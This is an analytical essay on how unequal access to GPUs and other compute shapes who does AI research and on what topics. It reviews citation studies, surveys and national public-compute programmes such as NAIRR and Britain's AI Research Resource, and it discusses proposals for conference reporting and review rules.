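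One respondent complained that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments", and that the experiments were limited because the authors lacked compute. If that is common, some of the missing evidence is in rejected papers, which seven of the eight conferences keep private. Another respondent wanted more compute but deliberately chose projects that didn't need it, and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. In a citation study, a successful paper by that person would count as evidence that researchers can do well without many GPUs, but the study wouldn't show which project they would have chosen with more.

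## Has unequal access changed who does AI research, and on what?

When researchers with few GPUs keep choosing projects that don't need more, this should gradually change who publishes at the leading conferences. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) looked for this change in 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of these conferences cover AI, and the other 47 cover fields such as software engineering and mobile computing.

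### Who lost ground at the conferences?

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The result surprised most of the field, and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, soon took over much of AI research. Ahmed and Wahed wanted to know how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences if this hadn't happened.

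Comparing the years before and after 2012 wouldn't answer that, because firms and universities were changing what they published across the whole of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used the non-AI conferences as a guide to what would have happened anyway. Their method, generalised synthetic control, predicts how many papers a group would have had at one AI conference in one year:

expected papers = usual level + year effect + *b* × conference size + λ × *f*

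The term *f* stands for hidden trends shared by all the conferences, estimated from the non-AI ones, and λ is how strongly this AI conference followed them before 2012. The estimated effect of deep learning is the actual number minus the expected number. The table gives the average effect from 2012 to 2019, in papers per AI conference per year.

| Group | Each paper counted in full | Credit split among authors |
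|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The middle column credits a paper to every group with at least one author on it. The right-hand column gives a university only a fraction of the credit for a paper written mostly at Google. By that count, every group of universities outside the top 50 lost ground.

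Across the ten AI conferences, the middle column works out to about eight more papers a year than predicted for each top-50 university and about 1.4 fewer for each university ranked 201–300. The prediction allows for conference size, and AI conferences grew quickly, so a university could fall short of it and still publish more papers than before. Ahmed and Wahed also estimate a 25% loss for universities ranked 301–500, but they divided by an average over all 57 conferences. AI conferences are probably larger than that average, which would make the percentage loss smaller.

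Most of the firms' extra papers were joint work with universities, about 41 per conference per year compared with 8 that firms wrote alone. Firms gained 26 joint papers with the top 50 universities and 4 with the 200 universities ranked 301–500. Access to a company's GPUs through a co-author was therefore mostly limited to students at top universities.

The results survived several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect between 2009 and 2012 when they pretended that the change had come in 2009, and none when they treated software engineering as if it were AI. Using rankings from 2011, which deep learning can't have influenced, gave nearly the same gains and losses. However, they acknowledge that if firms moved researchers out of other fields and into AI, the non-AI conferences are a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise, and the estimate for firms is too high.

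Showing that compute caused the change is harder, because deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and of people who knew how to train networks. Ahmed and Wahed compared the number of papers with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute behind the best-known models, and found that firms gained most as compute rose. But anything else that rose steeply after 2012, such as salaries, would fit the pattern equally well. The timing is better evidence. AlexNet was trained on two gaming GPUs, so a small university could have taken part at the start, and the firms' lead was small until 2014. It widened as researchers began to use dozens of GPUs at once, and by 2019 large technology firms had about 180 more papers per AI conference than predicted.

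Abstracts from one of the conferences, AAAI, also suggest that compute played a role. Between 2012 and 2018, authors at large firms wrote more about deep learning than authors at universities. Authors at firms and top universities also mentioned GPUs more than authors at lower-ranked universities, who wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about the cost of computation.

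### Who builds the largest models?

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models, meaning ones that were highly cited, historically important or the best at some task when they appeared. They called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University teams produced around 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone produced about 81% of them in 2022.

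A quarter of 650 is about 160 models, spread over several decades, so the 65% probably rests on a few dozen at most, but the fall is too big for the small sample to explain. Because the cut-off moves with the field, a university that kept training models of the same size would have dropped out of the top quarter as company budgets grew. ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of protein sequences, was the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels) from a university-led team. Even with the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, its training used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

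Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, updates the count with a broader measure that covers notable models of any size. Of the 95 released in 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and five were joint work. In 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, no notable model came from a university alone. Stanford, Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, the most productive universities over the past decade, have each produced 25 or 26 notable models since 2014, while OpenAI released 19 in 2025 alone. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, and it is incomplete. A model can qualify by being the best at something, which favours developers with large budgets.

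Academics have almost stopped training the best-known models, but they still do influential research. University researchers wrote 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' institutions are known, and company researchers wrote 11.5%. Universities also produced most of the 100 most-cited papers, and the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The 2024 figure may change, because citations take time to accumulate.

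Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at which topics academics had left. They counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021, covering the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Where such words became 10% more common, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.7%, and in language modelling it fell by 2.8%. This is a correlation, and words in an abstract are a rough guide to the hardware used. But the same words became 33% more common in company abstracts over the period and only 18% more common in academic ones.

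Many academics switched to studying models that companies had released. Google published BERT, a language model, in 2018. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of papers about BERT and related models at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, more than tripled to 65, about 3% of the programme. Companies had reasons to encourage this work. Meta's researchers, for example, hoped that outsiders would help reduce bias and toxic output in the OPT language models it released in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academics will have less say in how the field evaluates large models if they can only examine what companies choose to release.

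This shift needn't mean worse science. Many academics couldn't afford to train BERT, but they learned a lot about how such models work once they could download it. Still, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found AI research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially in work by companies and their university partners. If academics follow the companies' models, their own research probably narrows somewhat too.

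### Why weren't academics more worried?

The survey by Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology seems to contradict all this. They asked American researchers about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. About 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

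Academics were no more worried than people in industry that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade. They had spent less money on their most compute-intensive project but reported using about the same number of GPU-hours. But academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

The gap between 90% and 52% partly reflects the questions, since almost any successful project needs skilled people and far fewer need *large* amounts of compute. That makes 52% strikingly high. The GPU-hour comparison is also imprecise. Respondents chose from ranges, and the top one covered everything above 500,000 GPU-hours, so projects of one million and 50 million GPU-hours would look the same. Gelles and colleagues also point out that an hour on an old GPU counted as much as an hour on a new one. Among papers at NeurIPS in 2021,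 Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with a company author reported hardware five times as powerful on average as academic teams did, and that about 30% of the teams with a company author had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

Two of the survey's designers gave their explanation in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They thought academics with little compute had already adapted by choosing subfields and projects that didn't need much. They added that more compute might still help the next group of researchers and make new problems solvable.

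If they are right, the survey and the model counts can both be accurate. Suppose that 100 academics worked on AI in 2012 and 40 of them trained models close to the largest of the day. Over the next ten years, 15 of the 40 join companies and the other 25 switch to topics that need less compute. None of the 85 still at universities is now blocked by a lack of GPUs, so a survey of them would show little worry, even though universities no longer produce any large models. The world also produced about 258,000 AI publications in 2024 but fewer than a hundred notable models, so academics could stop producing notable models entirely and their share of the literature would hardly change.

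The sample supports the same conclusion. Gelles and colleagues drew most of their names from authors who had published in one of 20 leading journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. This source left out people who had already given up on those conferences or never got in. The people contacted still came from a wide range of universities. They used 423 American university email domains, 38% of which belonged to institutions ranked below 200th or unranked. The 533 people who answered were fewer than 2% of those on the list.

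Their explanation is unproven because nobody asked the respondents why they had chosen their topics. But it fits the finding that the heaviest users of compute worried most, since researchers who chose work that needs less compute would have less reason to worry. The others' lack of worry doesn't show that they would have chosen the same topics with more GPUs.

The survey's date, a few months before ChatGPT, matters at least as much. Gelles and colleagues concluded that compute shortages mainly affected people who worked on very large models, a small minority at the time. By 2024 about a third of papers at the leading conferences dealt with foundation models. Much of that research needs only a few GPUs, but the group of researchers who depend on someone's large training run is no longer small. The respondents also expected better algorithms to matter more than compute in the coming decade.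 Their answers from 2022 are weak evidence about the position of a doctoral student starting in 2026.

### Rich universities and poor ones

Averages for "academia" hide large differences between universities. Allen and Taufer divided the 146 American universities in the top category for research activity into those in states that have historically received little federal research money and the rest. The median university in the first group spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 financial year, compared with $14.9 million in the second. These totals include work that needs no GPUs, such as theory. But a department with less than half the money will struggle to buy machines or pay someone to run them.

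Grants are also getting harder to win. At the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computing research, total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the number of new grants fell by about 20%. The success rate fell from 26% to 19%, so a researcher now has to write about five proposals for each grant instead of four. Large universities have staff who help to write proposals, while professors at small ones often write their own between classes. In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer argue that such deadlines favour places that already have teams and partners in place.

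Even on America's shared national academic supercomputers, research-heavy universities accounted for about three quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023. Those universities also do most of the research, so the figure alone doesn't show that anyone was treated unfairly.

America's historically Black colleges and universities published few papers at the top AI conferences even before GPUs mattered. Ahmed and Wahed counted 260 from all 55 of them between 2000 and 2019, including 157 from South Carolina State. Microsoft alone had 3,302. Deep learning made no detectable difference to the number from Black colleges, perhaps because it was already so low. Unequal access to compute can't explain the original gap, but it may make the gap harder to close.

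### Rich countries and poor ones

The differences between countries are larger still. Roughly 15% of the world's people live in Sub-Saharan Africa, but authors there wrote 0.83% of the world's English-language AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Authors in Latin America and the Caribbean wrote 1.21%. Excluding the more than one third of publications with no known location raises these shares to about 1.3% and 1.9%.

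The AI Index counts about 11,000 AI authors and inventors in Brazil, only slightly more than in Switzerland, although Brazil has more than twenty times the population. The talent figures cover 21 countries, none of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. They count people by where they work, so Latin American and African researchers who have moved abroad count towards their new country.

Publication shares also depend on university budgets, language and the number of doctoral programmes, and no study cited here separates their effects from that of compute. But prices must make some difference, because a GPU costs about as much in Lagos or Bogotá as in Boston, and often more after import taxes, while salaries and grants are far lower. Obando-Ceron and Castro made the same point about South America, where they put the price of a single GPU at twenty months of minimum wage.

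Many researchers have responded to unequal access to compute by moving, but that may be getting harder. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

China shows that a country can catch up. In 2021, 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers had a Chinese author, and in 2024, 41 did. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that Chinese research organisations, using state money and compute, had trained a sizeable share of the large models built outside companies. The gap between universities and companies may therefore be narrower in China, but few governments in poorer countries could afford similar support.

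### Researchers who leave for companies

In the example of the 100 academics, 15 left for companies. The real number is hard to determine, but several large studies have found that such moves have become more common. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites a figure of 70% for the share of new AI PhDs who go straight to industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift of AI researchers to the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university job.

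Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to move to industry. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, compared the top 1% of earners among AI researchers in industry and at universities. Adjusted for inflation, top pay in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while at universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year. Moves to industry sped up around 2017, the year Google's researchers introduced the Transformer, and young researchers joining large established firms accounted for most of the increase.

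The study covers 42,000 researchers over two decades, so these top 1% salaries went to a few hundred people at most. The most extreme offers are even less representative of ordinary careers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, half the gift that made Harvard's Kempner Institute possible. They suggest that such sums may lead other experts to reconsider their careers.

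It is hard to tell how many researchers leave academia for compute and how many for pay, because the firms that pay the most also have the most compute. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, researchers who used more compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia, so higher university pay alone might not have kept some of them.

Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, according to the Chicago study's abstract, which Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) reproduces. Jurowetzki and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion from 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers. In their data, summarised in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), people who spent longer in industry produced work that was less cited, less novel and less disruptive. (A disruptive paper is one that later authors cite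 without citing the work it built on.)

Researchers who move to companies may be just as inventive as before even if their papers look worse, because their employers may keep their best work secret. Whether or not they are as inventive, small labs can read fewer of their results. The university also loses a supervisor who could have taught students to work on large models. But some of the people who left went on to build the open-weight models that academics now use.

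### Paying for AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors. They now do some research work, so access to them is another resource that researchers can be short of.

AI agents could help small labs most. Besiroglu and colleagues list engineering skill among the main causes of the gap between universities and companies, since training on many GPUs takes specialists and most doctoral students work alone or in small teams. In the replication study by Wang, Meng and colleagues, having an agent repair a paper's code cost about $140, which a student who could never hire an engineer can probably afford.

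Running agents all day is expensive. For a while, flat monthly subscriptions hid much of the cost. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw and began charging for that use by the token. The head of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, said the subscriptions weren't built for such heavy use (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, saw some signs that nearly free AI was ending but thought it too soon to be certain. In August, *From the AI Frontier* (2026), a West Virginia University newsletter, reported that Anthropic was rationing access to Claude because it had run out of compute.

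A department can buy a machine once and use it for five years, but agents billed by the token are a running cost, like cloud rental, and most academics have no budget for that. They can instead run an open-weight model on their own GPUs and pay only for electricity. The strongest open-weight models don't fit on four GPUs, so a small lab has to use a weaker one. Frontier labs can also let their staff use models that nobody outside can buy.

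Tadepalli's formula for progress at a frontier company gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose one group has a hundred times as much compute as another and can also afford enough agents to multiply its labour by ten, while the poorer group can afford none. The poorer group then progresses about one twenty-eighth as fast, instead of an eighth as fast without the agents, because

(1 ÷ 100)^0.45 × (1 ÷ 10)^0.55 ≈ 0.035

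The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the formula wasn't designed for university labs. But until now money has bought hardware more easily than good colleagues, so a clever group with four GPUs could rely on its talent. AI agents weaken that advantage if the best ones stay expensive, and strengthen it if cheap ones are good enough.

No one has yet surveyed what researchers spend on agents, as the 2024 survey did for GPUs. The citation studies wouldn't measure this spending either, because a group that gets ahead by spending $50,000 on model fees could still report four GPUs.

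## Would public compute or different publishing rules help?

Governments can lend researchers hardware they couldn't buy, and the United States and Britain both have national programmes that lend out GPUs. Conferences can ask for evidence that takes less compute to produce, but such rules are mostly still proposals. Two papers at ICML argued for them in 2026.

### Borrowing GPUs in the United States

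The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has run as a pilot since January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot mostly gives researchers time on machines that universities already run with federal money. It also offers cloud credits and access to models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These could cover some of the agent fees that most departments have no budget for.

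*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) explains how to apply. A researcher at an American institution writes a proposal of up to three pages, about a third of which estimates the GPU-hours for each experiment and shows the arithmetic. In roughly monthly rounds, at least two reviewers judge whether the plan is feasible and whether the team needs the hardware and has the experience to use it. A committee with a member from every supplier then matches the chosen projects to machines, and it can grant less computing time than requested. Applicants hear back within three months. Those who succeed wait another one to three weeks for access and have a year to use their time.

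Requests have no upper limit, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but supply is short. In January 2026 the federally funded machines on offer had about 1,360 H100-class GPUs across five systems, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud contributions. By comparison, Harvard's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs for one university, while the federal machines also serve other programmes.

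The NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. It had reached a little over 400 after 18 months. Many projects apply machine learning to other subjects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one that trains a model to recognise crop pests and another that automates radiotherapy planning for cervical cancer. A student who wants to study pre-training therefore competes for compute with researchers in other fields.

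In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The centre will run a single web portal, train users and coordinate suppliers. It won't add GPUs, because NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out buying or running the hardware that researchers use. Proposals for a full-scale NAIRR had asked for $2.25 billion. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress hadn't authorised the full version when NSF advertised the centre in September 2025.

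### What does one allocation buy?

Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a GPU similar to an H100. That number didn't change between July 2025 and April 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Isambard-AI is nearly five times the size of Kempner's cluster and about 1/270 the size of Colossus 2.

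The easiest way to get time on the UK's national AI supercomputers is the Gateway route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. UKRI, the national research funder, awards each successful project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. A staff member reads each application and puts it in one of three tiers. The top tier gets resources first, with priority for people who have never used the national machines, and UKRI draws lots if necessary. Successful applicants usually get access about a month after applying, but they receive no money.

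The next table shows how many training runs an award would cover, based on the timings that Khandelwal and colleagues measured for the Pythia models on four H100s and the Allen Institute's own figure for pre-training Olmo 3. The last column is for the largest award on offer in 2026, 1.4 million GPU-hours.

| Model | GPU-hours per run | Runs from 10,000 GPU-hours | Runs from 1.4 million GPU-hours |
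|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 190 | 52 | 7,300 |
| Pythia-1B | 770 | 13 | 1,800 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3,000 | 3 | 470 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6,600 | 1 | 210 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1,050,000 | About a hundredth | 1 |

With thirteen runs of Pythia-1B, a group could compare two training methods using six runs each, which is enough to measure the noise. Few academics could do that on their own hardware. But ten thousand GPU-hours over three months is between four and five GPUs running day and night, about as many as a typical academic already uses for a few days at a time. A Gateway award gives the researcher newer chips, months instead of days, and the chance to use many GPUs at once. It could also cover 64 GPUs for six and a half days, if the machine's scheduler allows it, which would let a group test a sharding method like ZeRO.

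The *AI open access call* (2026) offered bigger awards, of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, from a pool of 8 million. The largest award would cover the pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with a quarter of the hours left over, but the pool has room for only five awards of that size. Each applicant scores up to five rival proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. The organisers assign reviewers so that a low score for a rival can't help the reviewer's own bid. The leader of an academic project must be at least a lecturer, so a doctoral student can't apply alone.

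Whoever allocates time on a national machine has to choose between many small awards and a few large ones. According to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. Sharing its 5,448 GPUs equally among those projects all year would have given each between five and six. A machine that size can't both let a few groups train a model like Olmo 3 and give everyone roughly what Khandelwal and colleagues found that academics already had.

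### Has it worked?

London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the British programme for the government. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two fifths said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. These are the opinions of people who received free compute, so they can't show what those people would have done without it or what happened to applicants who got nothing.

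The evaluators found that capacity met demand in the period they studied, though they saw signs of strain by the end. The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, says every call for access in the first year drew more requests than it could meet. The evaluation covered the set-up and early operation of the programme, so demand may have grown since. The government plans to make the programme 20 times its early-2025 size by 2030.

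A second consultancy, Technopolis, forecast that demand for AI compute would rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure is hard to believe as a measure of British use, because it equals about four million H100s running all year, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 2. Technopolis also found that academics get just under a third of their compute from national facilities. That is more plausible but may be too high, since the survey probably reached more users of those facilities than other researchers.

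Other countries are also short of public compute. In 2023, Canada's national platform could meet only about a fifth of the demand for GPUs. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that Australia's overstretched supercomputers are pushing academics towards private facilities, which may not suit their work.

### Could free compute widen the gap?

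Gelles and colleagues warned that subsidised compute might worsen inequality if researchers still lack data and skilled colleagues. The heaviest users of compute, who worried most in the survey about running short, have the strongest reason to apply for time on a public machine and the most experience to cite in their applications. If they get most of that time, the gap between heavy and light users grows.

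The survey also asked which of five kinds of government help would be useful. Grants got 325 votes, compute 268, data 238, technical staff 148, and guidelines and standards 124. A grant can pay for a student, a dataset or a GPU, whereas computer time can be used only for computation. One respondent wanted taxes to fund "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware". Hardware does age quickly. Isambard-AI was the world's eleventh most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later.

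Some evidence from older American programmes supports the warning. Allen and Taufer report that research-heavy universities used about three quarters of the time on the national academic machines and supplied 71% of the users, so their average user got only about 1.2 times as much time as the average user from elsewhere. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from who applies and gets in, and capping award sizes wouldn't change it much. ACCESS, the current programme for sharing those machines, already offers small, quickly approved awards for first projects and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its present NSF funding ends in 2027.

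The newer programmes have rules that partly answer the objection. The Gateway route gives priority to newcomers. NAIRR has added a start-up award of up to three months, with an online form and a decision within two weeks, so that beginners can time some jobs before making a larger request. For big awards, however, both countries still favour experience. The British call includes previous GPU use among its criteria, and Dahan lists a lack of demonstrated experience at a similar scale among the common weaknesses of NAIRR proposals. This preference is reasonable because a team that has never used a hundred GPUs will probably waste many of its hours, but it means that a lab without an engineer may never qualify for a big award.

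The respondents preferred grants, but they still valued compute, ranking it second, ahead of data and staff. Scientists in the XSEDE study also published more when they got more computer time. Gelles and colleagues make a good case for paying for people along with the machines, but a much weaker one against providing the machines.

### What conferences ask for now

Conferences can reduce the need for compute because their reviewers decide how many experiments a paper needs. Among the major machine learning conferences, NeurIPS has the most formal rules on compute. Its authors have filled in a checklist since 2021. One question asks whether the paper gives the processor type, memory and running time for each experiment, and the guidelines also ask for total compute and any extra compute the project used. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" and give a reason.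 For their 2025 conferences, ICLR encouraged a voluntary reproducibility statement, and ICML had no comparable compulsory question about compute.

Compliance is patchy, and in both citation studies most papers left out at least some hardware details. NLP conferences have their own checklist, which may help explain why NLP authors report hardware more often than they used to. Authors who give details choose different ones, so readers can't compare one paper's number of GPUs with another's running time.

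A standard form for reporting total GPU-hours on each type of GPU, including failed runs, would solve that last problem. Readers could also use the totals to estimate energy use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 770 hours for Pythia-1B come to at most about 540 kilowatt-hours, before counting cooling and the rest of the machine. Collecting the information takes almost no effort, because most clusters log it. The form wouldn't give researchers more GPUs, but it would let readers see how much compute a gain took. It could also backfire if reviewers take a small total as a sign of a weak paper.

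### Cheap tracks and cheap baselines

*The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* (2026), a position paper at ICML, calls for standard reporting of compute and energy, a low-compute benchmark track where entrants compete within a fixed budget, and a rule that every paper compare its method with a lightweight baseline. It argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits won't close the gap without such changes.

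The contest that produced Muon is good evidence that low-compute tracks are useful. But entrants tune their methods to the small budget, as the missing weight decay showed, so a winning method is only a candidate for larger tests.

A low-compute baseline shows readers what the extra compute achieved, as ordinary fine-tuning did for Google's CIFAR-10 system. A rule requiring one works only if authors tune the baseline properly, because a large lab could otherwise make its own method look better by comparing it with a badly configured one. Tuning a small model takes little compute, and a reviewer with a few GPUs could check it.

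### Judging small experiments by what they predict

A bigger change would be to judge papers by different criteria. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that reviewers treat scale and complexity as signs of depth, which shuts out small labs. Under the proposed alternative, researchers first state an idea about how a system works and where the idea should apply. They then work out a pattern that should appear in a modern model if the idea is right. Finally, they design the simplest experiment that could reveal the pattern, and include a case in which it should weaken or vanish.

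Mixup, for instance, is a 2018 method that trains a model on blends of two examples, with the labels blended in the same proportion. If the method works as intended, the model's scores should change in roughly a straight line as one image fades into the other. Anybody can check this on a small network and learn more about the method than they would from another 0.1 points of accuracy.

Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers to judge whether the experiment fits the claim, rather than demand a record score or a larger model when the claim isn't about large models. Benchmarks would remain useful for testing how widely a result applies. In some of the best low-budget work, the experiment already fits the claim, as in Liu and colleagues' search for self-correction in DeepSeek's base model.

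Diaz-Rodriguez discusses several serious objections. Researchers who design their own test can unintentionally design one that confirms what they already believe, which is harder to do with a public benchmark. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and control cases can make a targeted test at least as rigorous. That is true only if the control is good, and the paper's hypothetical example shows how hard it is to design a good one. The example tests the idea that attention makes language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. In the imagined experiment, researchers give three open-weight models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and measure how similar the continuation is to the prompt. The control is a simple recurrent network, which has no attention and shows no trend.

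But a longer prompt also gives any competent model more information about the topic, with or without attention. The recurrent network might show no trend because it writes poor text. A better control would be a recurrent model that writes as well as the Transformers, but somebody would have to pay to train one or find one to download. Reviewers who ask a small lab for more experiments are sometimes unfair, but they can also be right that there is a real gap in the evidence.

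### The price of accepting less evidence

Another objection is that governments should address inequality through funding, and conferences should keep their standards of evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that standards which exclude many researchers also harm knowledge, because good ideas never get published. That is plausible, but false leads also do harm, and other people use time and compute on them. Moonshot used a large amount of compute to find out what Muon needed at scale. If conferences accepted many more ideas based on small tests, companies and larger academic groups would have to sort through them, and might skip ideas from unknown labs first.

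Small experiments can also mislead, as they did with the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. An experiment can find the pattern its author predicted and still be a poor guide to training a larger model. Diaz-Rodriguez's insistence on stating the scope of a claim would help, though readers often remember a claim without its scope.

Publishing rules could match the evidence they require to the breadth of a paper's claim. A paper about why a small model behaves as it does needs only small models. A paper that recommends a method for general use should show that the gain holds across a wide range of budgets, which often takes less compute than one enormous run. Training two methods four times each at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is a little over a third of the compute in the thirteen Pythia-1B runs that a Gateway award would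 cover, and the rest could go to tuning. Such an experiment might well have revealed the problem with the 2020 rule.
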